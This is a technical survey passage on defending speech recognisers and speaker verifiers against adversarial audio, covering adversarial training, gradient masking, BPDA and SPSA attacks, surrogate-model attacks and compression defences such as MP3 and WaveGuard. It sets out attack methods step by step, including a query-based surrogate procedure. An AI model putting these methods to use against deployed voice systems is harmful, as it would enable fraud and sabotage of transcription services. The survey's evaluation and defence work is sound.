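Adversarial training protects a speech model against real attackers only if three premises hold:

1. The attack that runs during training finds changes close to the worst in some set S, such as all perturbations that change no audio sample by more than ε.
2. By training on these changes, the model learns to withstand every change in S.
3. Real attackers stay within S.

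The min-max objective uses a fixed S, which the developer chooses, usually for mathematical convenience. An attacker has no reason to stay within S.

### The search for the worst change

Jati's FGSM-trained model failed under PGD, which showed that FGSM searches S badly. PGD searches better, but a few steps are not always enough. The systems that Joshi and colleagues trained against seven-step PGD did much worse against 500 steps. Training against 500 steps would need 501 passes per update instead of eight, about 63 times as many.

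Adversarial training can also make the attack it depends on less effective. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used gradient-based attacks to train a handwritten-digit classifier against three types of perturbation at once. The model appeared to resist all three, but for two of them this was only because its gradients had become useless to the attacks. Attacks that need no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. The training attacks had been missing harmful perturbations, even though the training loss was low.

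### Resistance to the changes found

In keyword spotting, a model can learn to withstand most of the perturbations a strong attack finds, and Mousavi reports 83% accuracy under attack. Free transcription is much harder to defend. *TransferBreaker* reports a direct test on Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned for Polish and Portuguese. The attack used each trained model's own gradients and kept the perturbation at least 27 dB below the speech. After standard adversarial fine-tuning, the WER was 54% to 62% under this attack, compared with 13% to 26% on clean speech. After ordinary fine-tuning, it was 84% to 110% even under a weaker attack computed on the public model before fine-tuning. Adversarial training therefore helped, but the transcripts were still unusable.

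Longer training made little difference. Doubling it from four passes over the Polish data to eight lowered the WER under the weaker attack from 44.0% to 41.5% for Whisper and from 33.7% to 31.4% for wav2vec 2.0. Each pass took about seven times as long as one in ordinary fine-tuning (2.91 hours against 0.42 for Whisper). *TransferBreaker* attributes the limited benefit to the task. Whisper chooses from more than 50,000 text pieces at every step of a long output, and standard adversarial training is meant to make all of these choices insensitive to every small change in the audio. This explanation fits the better results on keywords, where the model makes one choice among a few words.

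### Changes outside the set

A limit on the change per sample matches human hearing poorly. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone at a tenth of full scale by one sample, a sixteenth of a millisecond, changes individual samples by up to 0.039. That is about twenty times the budget of 0.002 in Jati's experiments, yet the tone sounds the same. An attacker can make large numerical changes of this kind without adding audible noise. Some attackers do not compute an additive perturbation. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) lists one black-box attack that relies on signal processing instead of optimisation.

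In a June 2026 preprint, Liao and colleagues describe an attack designed to fall outside the usual set of small changes to the waveform. A pretrained speech model turns the recording into learned features, which represent speech sounds at a higher level than individual samples. The attack alters these features to make a recogniser less likely to produce the correct transcript. A neural vocoder, a network that generates audio from features, then synthesises the sentence again. The attack limits how much the features change, but the new waveform does not have to match the original sample by sample.

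The tests used Whisper-small and 999 recordings from LibriSpeech. The table compares the undefended model with four models that each underwent a different kind of adversarial training.

| Attack | WER, undefended | WER, four adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.70–5.86% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.13–9.80% |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20–16.98% |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum and variance tuning | 78.84% | 30.29–39.14% |
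| SlothSpeech, a denial-of-service attack | 39.50% | 8.71–9.38% |
| Audio prefix that silences Whisper | 99.52% | 5.94–6.11% |
| Changed features, resynthesised speech | 75.43% | 67.23–71.26% |

Adversarial training removed most of the effect of PGD but did little against the feature attack. On Mandarin speech, it cut the character error rate from 69.01% to between 15% and 17% under PGD, but only from 72.25% to about 66% under the feature attack.

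Resynthesis alone does not explain the errors, because the resynthesised speech had a WER of only 6.6% when Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that works against the recogniser. The attack also worked over the air in a small test, in which they played 100 utterances by three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The WER was 7.45% for the clean recordings and 78.23% for the attacked ones.

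Changing the architecture weakened the attack more than adversarial training did. Without a defence, the same attacked audio produced a WER of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and 40% on a HuBERT-based one.

### What a transferred attack can show

Liao and colleagues prepared all these attacks on an undefended Whisper-small, so the low figures for PGD show resistance to transferred perturbations, not to an adaptive attacker. The difference can be large. Pal and colleagues tested a speaker recogniser trained with ten-step PGD against both kinds of attack in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020). Its accuracy was 97.30% both on clean speech and under PGD perturbations from an undefended model, but fell to 75.55% under 40-step PGD that used the recogniser's own gradients.

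*TransferBreaker* allows the same comparison for transcription. The adversarially fine-tuned models had WERs of 54% to 62% under a white-box attack, but only 34% to 44% when the attack was generated on the public model they were fine-tuned from. Liao's trained models are related to the undefended Whisper-small in much the same way, so an adaptive PGD attack would probably raise the 8–10% considerably.

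An attacker who knew nothing of the defence reached 67% to 71% with the feature attack. An adaptive attacker could send the same audio or search for more harmful audio, so these figures are a minimum for the harm the attack can do to these models.

Liao and colleagues do not state the budget they used for adversarial training, so it is hard to tell how far the attacks are from the training data. Their PGD attack had a budget of 0.02, the largest of the five they tried.

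### Is it still the same utterance?

If resynthesis had made the words unintelligible, Whisper's errors would be reasonable and the audio would not count as an adversarial example. Liao and colleagues first measured sound quality with three programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording on a five-point scale. Clean speech scored 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76, and the feature attack scored 2.95, 3.53 and 3.59. PGD scored lower on all three, at 2.76, 3.09 and 3.31. These scores are weak evidence that resynthesis preserved the words, because a clear recording of a different sentence could score just as well.

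In a listening study, ten volunteers each judged two sets of 100 samples. In the first set, they compared clean and attacked versions of a recording and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. In the second, they heard only attacked audio and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of the samples. When they wrote down what they heard, their WER was 5.47%.

The transcription result matters most because people understood nearly all the words in audio on which Whisper-small had a WER of 75%. The study is small, and it gives no human error rate for the clean recordings, so it is unclear how many of the listeners' mistakes the attack caused. Even if the attack caused all of them, the speech would still be the same utterance for transcription. For speaker recognition, the attack would also have to leave the voice the same, and the volunteers were not asked to say who was speaking.

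If a service transcribes uploaded files that nobody plays, an attacker can use changes that a person would notice at once, which makes the set of possible attacks even larger.

### Training on more kinds of attack

A defender can reply that these results call for broader training. Hybrid adversarial training, the method that Pal and colleagues propose, computes each training perturbation from three losses at once:

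L_adv = L_CE + L_FS + L_M

L_CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. L_FS, the feature-scattering loss, compares the model's outputs for a batch of clean recordings and the altered batch, and the attack pushes the two groups of outputs apart without using the speakers' names. L_M is a margin loss based on the gap between the scores of the true speaker and the most similar wrong speaker. The attack takes ten steps to raise the sum of these losses, with a budget of 0.002, and the model then trains on clean and altered recordings together.

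The table shows the accuracy of a model that identified 251 speakers from LibriSpeech. All attacks were white-box with a budget of 0.002, and all except FGSM took 40 steps.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Margin attack | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 9.59% | 12.37% | 77.50% |
| PGD | 97.30% | 88.78% | 75.55% | 75.34% | 96.35% |
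| Feature scattering | 96.12% | 82.85% | 53.19% | 32.54% | 96.47% |
| Hybrid | 97.68% | 90.06% | 78.84% | 78.52% | 96.67% |

Training on feature scattering alone protected almost completely against feature scattering but poorly against the margin attack. The hybrid method did best against every attack, but its gain over PGD training on the two hardest ones was modest, at about three points. Details of the training can matter much more than the extra losses. Pal's PGD-trained model reached 77% under 20-step PGD, while Jati's very similar model, trained with the same budget and number of PGD steps, had reached only 45%.

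Hybrid training improves the search within S but does not change S, because all three losses use the same limit per sample. Pal and colleagues left attacks with other limits, and attacks masked by louder sounds, for future work. This gap matters because an attack based on Euclidean size had almost completely defeated Jati's PGD-trained model.

Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, trained on a wider set of attacks. They fine-tuned a detector that separates genuine from synthetic speech, using FGSM, PGD with a Euclidean limit, and a third attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The training program more often chose the attacks that the detector currently handled worst, and it kept a share of clean recordings. The average equal error rate under white-box attack fell from 78.7% to 12.5%.

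On clean recordings, the equal error rate rose from 2.3% to 8.8%. A service that screens mostly unattacked audio would therefore make almost four times as many mistakes, though Kawa and colleagues call the result satisfactory. The detector also became worse against some weak transferred attacks that had barely affected it before. The tests used the same three kinds of attack as the training, so they do not show whether the protection extends to other kinds.

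Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, tested adversarial training against perturbations that disturb a model's internal representations. They trained a speech tokenizer, which converts audio into units for a language model, on speech with random noise and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 attacked recordings. On a test of spoken commands, fine-tuning raised the score under attack from 62.4 to 77.9. The score on clean speech hardly changed, but the score with random noise fell from 92.9 to 89.3. The test used the same attack as the training, and that attack does not use the new tokenizer's gradients.

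The obvious next step is to train a recogniser on resynthesised speech. Liao and colleagues recommend defences that take features into account but did not test any. Their attack takes about ten seconds per utterance on one graphics card, so attacking 100,000 training utterances once would take about 12 days.

### Costs and limits of broader training

Training against several attacks multiplies the computation. If a developer runs three seven-step attacks on each clip and trains only on the most damaging result, one update needs at least 22 forward-backward passes, instead of eight with a single attack. Tramèr and Boneh tested this strategy on image classifiers, along with one that trains on the results of all the attacks. Models trained against several kinds of perturbation usually had 5–10% additional error compared with models trained against each kind separately.

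They also proved, using a simple artificial task, that two kinds of robustness can conflict. The input contains one strong cue to the right answer and many weak ones. A faint change to every value can reverse all the weak cues but hardly affects the strong one, while a large change to a single value can reverse the strong cue but leaves the weak ones almost intact. A classifier must therefore rely on the strong cue to resist faint changes everywhere, and on the weak cues to resist a large change in one place. On this task, every classifier's error, averaged over the two kinds of attack, is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing. In audio, the corresponding changes would be a faint hiss throughout a recording and a loud click.

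Real speech contains more varied cues, so the conflict may be less severe. *RAMP* (2024), a later training method for image classifiers, still treats the loss of clean accuracy and the trade-off between kinds of perturbation as the two main obstacles.

*DeePen* (2025) retrained a deepfake detector on recordings altered in one, several or all of 17 ways, and found that training on one alteration could also help against others that seemed unrelated. But adversarially trained detectors can still be weak. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), their average equal error rates were 28% for detectors that worked on the waveform and 18% for those that worked on spectrograms.

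A model that resists each attack on a developer's list may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh found that faint noise and a small rotation of the image did more damage together than either did alone, even though the two changes shared one budget. Someone attacking a speech system could likewise add a small perturbation to resynthesised speech.

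## Gradient hiding and why it misleads

Adversarial training aims to remove the harmful perturbations within a budget, whereas gradient hiding only makes them harder to find. For a given recording and budget, a model is robust if no permitted perturbation causes an error. A model hides gradients if the gradients an attacker computes do not lead to harmful perturbations, even though some may exist.

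Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, express the difference as a quantity, which they call obscurity:

obscurity = L − L̂

L is the average loss when every input has the worst perturbation the budget allows, and L̂ is the average loss under the perturbations that a particular attack finds. Experiments measure only L̂, which can be low because the model is robust or because the attack searches badly. L is at least as high as the loss under a stronger attack. For example, an image classifier behind a denoiser had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation. A gradient-free attack by Uesato and colleagues reduced this to zero, so the entire 75% was due to the original attack's poor search.

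This effect has several names. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, call it "gradient masking". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) calls it "gradient hiding" and gives the example of models that have no gradient, such as decision trees. The speech security review *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) uses "gradient masking" only for training that penalises rapid changes in a model's output, and found no studies of such training in audio. Speech defences that quantise or compress recordings were already hiding gradients in the wider sense by then.

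### A worked example with rounding

Suppose a model receives a number x, computes the score 10x − 4.8 and chooses one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. A defence rounds x to the nearest 0.1 before the model receives it.

At x = 0.42, the model receives the rounded value 0.4 and computes a score of −0.8. A tiny change to x leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it does not move. At x = 0.46, the model receives 0.5, the score becomes 0.2 and the label flips. Without rounding, the score at 0.46 would be −0.2, and the label would not flip until x passed 0.48. Rounding has removed the gradient and halved the distance from 0.42 to the boundary, from 0.06 to 0.03.

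The table shows what a gradient attack that starts at x = 0.42 would find with three different budgets.

| Budget | No rounding: does a harmful change exist? | No rounding: does the attack find it? | Rounding: does a harmful change exist? | Rounding: does the attack find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No | – | No | – |
| 0.05 | No | – | Yes | No |
| 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

With a budget of 0.07, the test ranks the two models in the wrong order. The attack fools the model without rounding and fails against the one with rounding, although the model with rounding is easier to fool. PGD with a random starting point would sometimes avoid this mistake. If the starting point is drawn uniformly between 0.35 and 0.49, it lands beyond the boundary at 0.45 in about 29% of runs. A random start is unlikely to help with a recording of 160,000 samples, because the effects of random changes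 mostly cancel.

Rounding moves the boundary closer to some inputs and farther from others. For example, an input of 0.52 has to fall below 0.45 to change its label with rounding, but only below 0.48 without it. The gradient is zero for nearly all inputs, whether rounding makes them safer or less safe.

A similar trick defeats some methods that estimate robustness without running an attack. CLEVER is a score that uses gradients to estimate the smallest perturbation that would fool a model. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that this score is too high if the model contains a staircase function.

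### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of obfuscated gradients. A shattered gradient does not exist or is wrong, because a step in the calculation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. A speech defence that rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 on the 16-bit scale shatters the gradient. If a sample is equally likely to lie anywhere between two of these multiples, a change within a budget of 0.001 (about 33 of the original steps) can make it round to a different multiple in about 26% of cases. The rounded sample then changes by 256 steps, or 0.0078, nearly eight times the budget. Rounding therefore removes most small changes but enlarges the others, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can target the samples that will round to a different multiple.

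A stochastic gradient depends on random choices that the system makes at test time, such as the fresh noise a recogniser adds to each recording. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, tested this kind of defence on DeepSpeech2 with PGD perturbations 35 dB below the speech. The WER rose from 29% to 34% when the attacker averaged 16 gradients at each step instead of using one.

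Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in long calculations, such as a defence that repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as its next input. For example, a speech purifier might clean a recording by applying a denoising network 50 times. If each pass shrinks the gradient by a tenth, 0.5% of it remains at the end. If each pass enlarges it by a tenth, it grows 117-fold. Implementation errors can also make gradients wrong. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that purifiers built on diffusion models, which remove noise over many steps, have returned incorrect gradients, and that a tool called DiffBreak computes them correctly.

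Gradients can also disappear in a model that has no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of zero in ordinary networks that read marks on ballot papers. After training, these networks often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1, and limited numerical precision made the gradient of the usual loss zero. A different loss, computed from the raw scores before they were converted into probabilities, restored the gradient. A speaker verifier with two possible answers could fail in the same way, and a careless tester would then report it as robust.

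### How seven published defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2018. All nine claimed some robustness to white-box attacks, without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table gives the accuracy each of the seven methods retained when used alone, within the type of budget its paper had specified. All seven protect image classifiers.

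| Method | How it works | Form of obfuscation | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks by an input's distance from its neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | Stochastic | 0% |
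| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards one that a generative model finds more probable | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generative model | Vanishing | 55% |

The two remaining defences used adversarial training. A model trained on PGD examples kept 47% accuracy under attack, and a variant trained on iterative examples from a separate model kept 15% with a perturbation budget half as large. Athalye and colleagues could not lower either accuracy below the figure originally claimed.

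Hidden gradients can also harm the defender, as happened with thermometer encoding. A model that combined the encoding with adversarial training reportedly reached 80% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Under an attack that handled the encoding properly, its accuracy was only 30%. The encoding had weakened the attack that supplied the training examples, so the model never learned to resist the strongest perturbations.

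Researchers have continued to make this mistake despite these findings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes it in work on model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model. Several defences change the gradients that the reconstruction needs, and their developers tested them with fixed attacks. Simple adaptations of these attacks recovered substantially more private data.

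### BPDA: the real defence forwards, a substitute backwards

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real defence g in the forward pass and replaces it only in the backward pass. In the simplest case, the defence returns almost the same input, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker computes gradients as if g did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), with z = g(x)

In the rounding example, this gives a gradient of 10 at x = 0.42 instead of zero. An attack with steps of 0.01 then increases x and flips the label by the time x reaches 0.46. If the attacker also left rounding out of the forward pass, he would conclude that x must pass 0.48 and would give up with a budget of 0.05, although 0.46 is enough. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was much less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

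If g changes the input more heavily, the attacker needs a differentiable function that resembles g. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt step with a ramp. Because the gradients are approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

In speech, *WaveGuard* (2021) tested how close the substitute has to be. Ignoring the defence in the backward pass worked against quantisation and filtering even with quiet perturbations, but against downsampling only with loud ones. It failed against two defences that rebuild the waveform, one from a mel spectrogram (a coarse picture of the audio's energy at each frequency over time) and the other from a simple model of the voice (linear predictive coding). A likely reason is that the rebuilt waveforms sound like the original but differ from it sample by sample, so g(x) ≈ x no longer holds. The attacks on these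 two defences instead used differentiable versions of the transformations in the backward pass.

Attackers need to choose the substitute carefully. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reports that the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning used a faulty copy of the defence, which did not average the network's outputs over many runs. Against a correct copy, the attack reached its target label less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps. However, adversarial examples computed on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore ran the defended network forwards and used the undefended one for the gradients, which cut accuracy to 0.1%. They also warn that BPDA often weakens an attack unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

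### Attacks that only query the model

An attacker can also avoid gradients altogether by changing the input and observing how the output changes. Uesato and colleagues use a method called SPSA, which adds a random pattern v of +1s and −1s to the input, subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two results:

ĝ = v · [ J(x + h·v) − J(x − h·v) ] / 2h

J is the score the attacker wants to change, and h is the size of the probe. SPSA averages this estimate over many patterns and then takes a step as PGD would. In the rounding example, with a probe of h = 0.05, the scores at 0.47 and 0.37 are 0.2 and −0.8, which gives the true slope of 10. A probe of 0.01 would give a slope of zero, because both values round to 0.4. SPSA works on shattered gradients because its probes are large enough to cross the steps.

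SPSA cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to below 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA. It cut the accuracy of random resizing and padding from 36% to below 1%. The model trained on PGD examples kept an accuracy just under the 47% already known, so SPSA found few perturbations that PGD had missed.

SPSA needs numerical scores, which a commercial recogniser may not return. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes attacks that need only the final decision, such as the transcribed sentence. Such an attack can start from audio that already produces the wrong output and move it gradually towards the original recording, keeping only steps that leave the output wrong. It doesn't use the model's gradient, so hiding the gradient does not directly interfere with it.

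### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

Papernot and colleagues give a more general reason why hiding gradients offers little protection. Even if a defender conceals the directions in which a model is sensitive, an attacker can learn them from another model that behaves similarly. In their attack, the attacker sees only the label that the target gives each input and builds a surrogate from those labels.

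1. The attacker collects a small set of typical inputs and asks the target to label them.
2. He trains his own network on these inputs and labels.
3. He uses the network's gradients to move each input in a direction in which the output changes quickly, asks the target to label the new inputs, and adds them to the training set.
4. After several rounds of training and expansion, he computes adversarial examples on his own network and sends them to the target.

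The third step concentrates the queries near the boundaries between labels, where the surrogate has to be most accurate. In the rounding example, the attacker would learn that the label changes between 0.44 and 0.46. A smooth model fitted to these answers has a gradient that points towards the boundary.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers of handwritten digits hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries, surrogates based on logistic regression (a simple linear method) produced adversarial examples that Amazon's classifier mislabelled in 96% of cases and Google's in 89%. These were small models with ten possible labels, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. Attacking a speech recogniser that outputs free text would probably take many more queries.

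The attack also worked against defensive distillation, a defence in which a network learns from the softened output probabilities of another. Distillation makes the gradients around the training data very small, so FGSM fails when the attacker computes it on the distilled network. Adversarial examples made on a surrogate succeeded at all the distillation settings tested, because the surrogate had learned the same boundaries without the small gradients. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) proposes another way to build surrogates for attacking defences with obfuscated gradients.

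A surrogate attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, because its success depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy under a transferred attack but had zero accuracy under the worst permitted perturbations. In speech, attackers often have access to a model similar to the target, because many recognisers are fine-tuned versions of public models such as Whisper. They can compute the attack on the public version without querying the target.

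### Warning signs and their other causes

Athalye and colleagues list the first five signs in the table, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds the last.

| Observation | Why it suggests hidden gradients | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones | An iterative attack should improve on a single step, so it has probably become stuck | A badly chosen step size, or extra steps that raise the loss without adding wrong words |
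| Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients | A white-box attack with too few steps or an unsuitable loss |
| An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails | The attacker could replace the whole recording | Steps too small to travel far enough |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | A guided search should beat a blind one | 100,000 random attempts against a single gradient run |
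| A larger budget does not increase success | The larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one | A step size that did not grow with the budget |
| Similar one-step attacks give very different results | The gradient's direction carries little useful information | Different aims, such as any error and one particular error |

All six observations show that at least one attack performed worse than it could have, but the cause may be a poorly configured attack rather than the defence. For example, an attack that takes 50 steps of 0.0001 can change a sample by at most 0.005. If a tester raises the budget from 0.005 to 0.02 and keeps these settings, the success rate will not rise, whatever the model. To find the cause, the tester has to rerun the attack with more steps, a larger step size and a different loss. If the anomaly remains, hidden gradients become the more likely explanation.

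Thermometer encoding showed one of the signs of gradient hiding before anyone broke it. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another model.

*Keep It Real* (2025) made a similar comparison for defences that compress images. One compression model, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Another, CRDR, remained accurate, and white-box PGD using its true gradients was the most effective attack on it, or nearly the most effective. This is normal for a model whose gradients are useful to an attacker, although BPDA sometimes did better against CRDR at the largest budget.

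In speech, *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* reports three of these checks for its method. Black-box attacks did less damage than white-box ones, PGD did more damage than FGSM, and accuracy approached zero as the allowed perturbation grew. The checks are useful because the method includes feature scattering, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* found signs of gradient masking in an image classifier trained with feature scattering.

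Passing the checks does not prove robustness either, since all the attacks may have missed the same perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the items on its longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Agreement between very different attacks is better evidence. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), an image classifier kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, and the two attacks usually reached similar losses on the same image. *Auto-ART* found no single procedure that detects masking in deterministic, random and multimodal systems alike.

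### When a higher cost of attack matters

The best argument for hiding gradients is that attackers have limited time and money. In the SPSA test on that image classifier, each of 40 steps used 8,192 probes, or about 330,000 per image. If a five-second recording needed as many probes, the attacker would have to send the recogniser about 455 hours of audio to alter one clip. A service that charges for each request or caps requests could make this impractical.

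A defender can also make surrogates harder to train. Papernot and colleagues found that attackers needed more queries for more complex models and for inputs with more values. Kilcher and Hofmann (2017), in *The best defense is a good offense*, propose slightly altering the probabilities a service returns, and report that this prevents an attacker from training a useful surrogate. However, if the most likely answer stays the same, this does not affect an attacker who uses only that answer.

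The defender can also conceal which defence is running. *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* reports that each of its image defences fails against an attack tailored to it. But an attack tailored to one defence is much weaker against another, so the proposed system switches between several at random. An attacker can optimise against all of them together, but this takes more computation and may require a larger perturbation.

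The extra work that gradient hiding creates for an attacker matters most when three conditions hold: the attacker cannot obtain the model or a closely related one, the service restricts queries, and every attack needs a new computation. An attempt to fool a speaker verifier during a live call might meet all three. The extra work matters much less if the attacker can download the model, or can do the work once and reuse the resulting perturbation on many recordings, as with the short prefix that stops Whisper from transcribing. Query limits are also weaker than they appear, because an attacker can spread queries across several accounts, as Papernot and colleagues point out.

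Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down does not make a model more robust, even if the attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This is correct if robustness means a property of the model itself. A company that wants to deter casual fraud may still value the delay, provided it reports the attack time separately from the accuracy under attack.

Hidden gradients also make more work for the defender. The company's own testers have to build the same substitutes and surrogates as an attacker, and they may have to repeat that work whenever the defence changes. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, re-implementing the ICLR defences took Athalye and colleagues five times as long as evaluating their security. A company can save its testers some of this work by giving them the undefended model and a differentiable version of the defence.

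## Compression, quantisation and neural codecs tested on speech

Lossy compression can remove a perturbation, hide the gradient, or both. An attack computed on the model alone does not use the compressor's gradient, so any protection against it comes from removing the perturbation. If an attack on the compressor and model together fails, either effect may be the reason, and repeating the attack with a better estimate of the gradient can show which.

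### MP3 on an end-to-end recogniser

An MP3 encoder uses a model of human hearing to discard sounds that listeners would not notice. Some attacks hide their perturbations among these sounds, so MP3 looked like a natural defence. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues tested this defence in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020), using a recogniser that combines CTC with attention. They trained four copies on about 130 hours of English speech, one on uncompressed recordings and the others on MP3 files at 128, 64 and 24 kbit/s. They then altered the acoustic features with FGSM, converted them back into audio and compressed the result at 24 kbit/s.

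For the model trained on uncompressed audio, the character error rate (the WER formula applied to letters) was 17.8% on the original recordings and 70.5% on the altered features. After MP3 compression it was 57.4%, which Andronic and colleagues report as a relative reduction of 18.6%. Most of this reduction came from converting the features back into audio, which lowered the error rate to 62.2% before MP3 was applied. MP3 accounted for 4.8 of the 13.1 points, and for between 5.2 and 6.6 points on the other three models.

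MP3 compression increased errors on speech with non-adversarial noise. With white noise 30 dB below the speech, the error rate rose from 19.1% to 29.1%. Andronic and colleagues conclude that MP3 reduces only adversarial noise. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on uncompressed audio performs poorly on MP3 at 24 kbit/s. Even with faint low-frequency noise, which barely affected the model, compression raised the error rate from 17.9% to 25.3%.

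The experiment used a one-step attack that did not account for the compressor. Carlini and Wagner had tested an attack that did account for compression in 2018. According to *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, they used BPDA to make adversarial examples that still worked after MP3 compression. These examples needed about 15 dB more distortion, which is a perturbation about 5.6 times as large in amplitude. MP3 therefore made the attack on that recogniser more audible but did not prevent it.

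### Image defences on DeepSpeech

Cahill, Seigel and van Dalen planned to try defences from image research on DeepSpeech. Their undated poster, *Defending a Speech Recogniser against Adversarial Examples*, from Cambridge University's engineering department and Apple, lists six methods but gives no results. The methods include thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning, adversarial training, running several networks in a random order, and changing the weights to push the network into the flatter parts of its activation functions.

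The sixth method passes the input through the Weierstrass function, a curve so jagged that it has no slope at any point. According to the poster, nobody can compute adversarial examples for a non-differentiable network. BPDA and attacks that only query the model disprove this claim. Thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning failed under adaptive attacks on images, so a test on speech would need an adaptive attack too.

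### WaveGuard: the price of an informed attack

*WaveGuard* uses compression to detect attacks rather than to repair the audio. It transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation, and rejects the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a set threshold. The idea is that a small change to the audio leaves the transcript of a genuine sentence intact but usually removes an attacker's hidden phrase.

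An informed attacker must therefore make both versions produce the target phrase t. The attack minimises

c·‖δ‖₂² + L(f(x + δ), t) + L(f(g(x + δ)), t)

where g is the transformation and c sets the penalty for a large perturbation. Whenever the attack succeeds, it lowers the permitted change per sample by a fifth and tries again. The experiments used DeepSpeech, 100 Common Voice recordings and target phrases such as "browse to evil dot com".

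The table gives the detector's accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which does not account for the detector, and the perturbation an informed attacker needed to reduce the detector's accuracy to chance. The perturbation is the average largest change per sample, in 16-bit steps, where full scale is 32,768.

| Transformation | Detection accuracy, uninformed attack | Perturbation needed by informed attack | Multiple of undefended model |
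|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81 | 1 |
| Filtering of high and low frequencies | 99.5% | 92 | 1.1 |
| Quantisation to 6 bits | 98.5% | 215 | 2.7 |
| Downsampling to 6 kHz and back | 100% | 342 | 4.2 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 2,167 | 27 |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 100% | 2,461 | 30 |

All five transformations look almost perfect in the first column of results. The other columns show that filtering added almost no protection against an informed attacker, while the two methods that rebuild the waveform forced the attacker to use a much louder perturbation. This perturbation was only 15 to 17 dB below the speech, compared with 45 dB for an undefended model. *WaveGuard* compares a gap of 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, so most listeners would probably notice the louder perturbation.

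Tests of linear predictive coding also show how much a poor gradient estimate can exaggerate a defence's strength. When the attacker used the identity function as a stand-in for the coder, the detector caught every attack at a perturbation limit of 16,000 steps, almost half of full scale. With a differentiable version of the coder, 2,167 steps were enough, so the first attack overstated the required perturbation more than sevenfold. The second attack still needed a perturbation 27 times larger than the undefended model required. This is better evidence that the coder makes attacks harder, although a stronger attack might reduce the difference.

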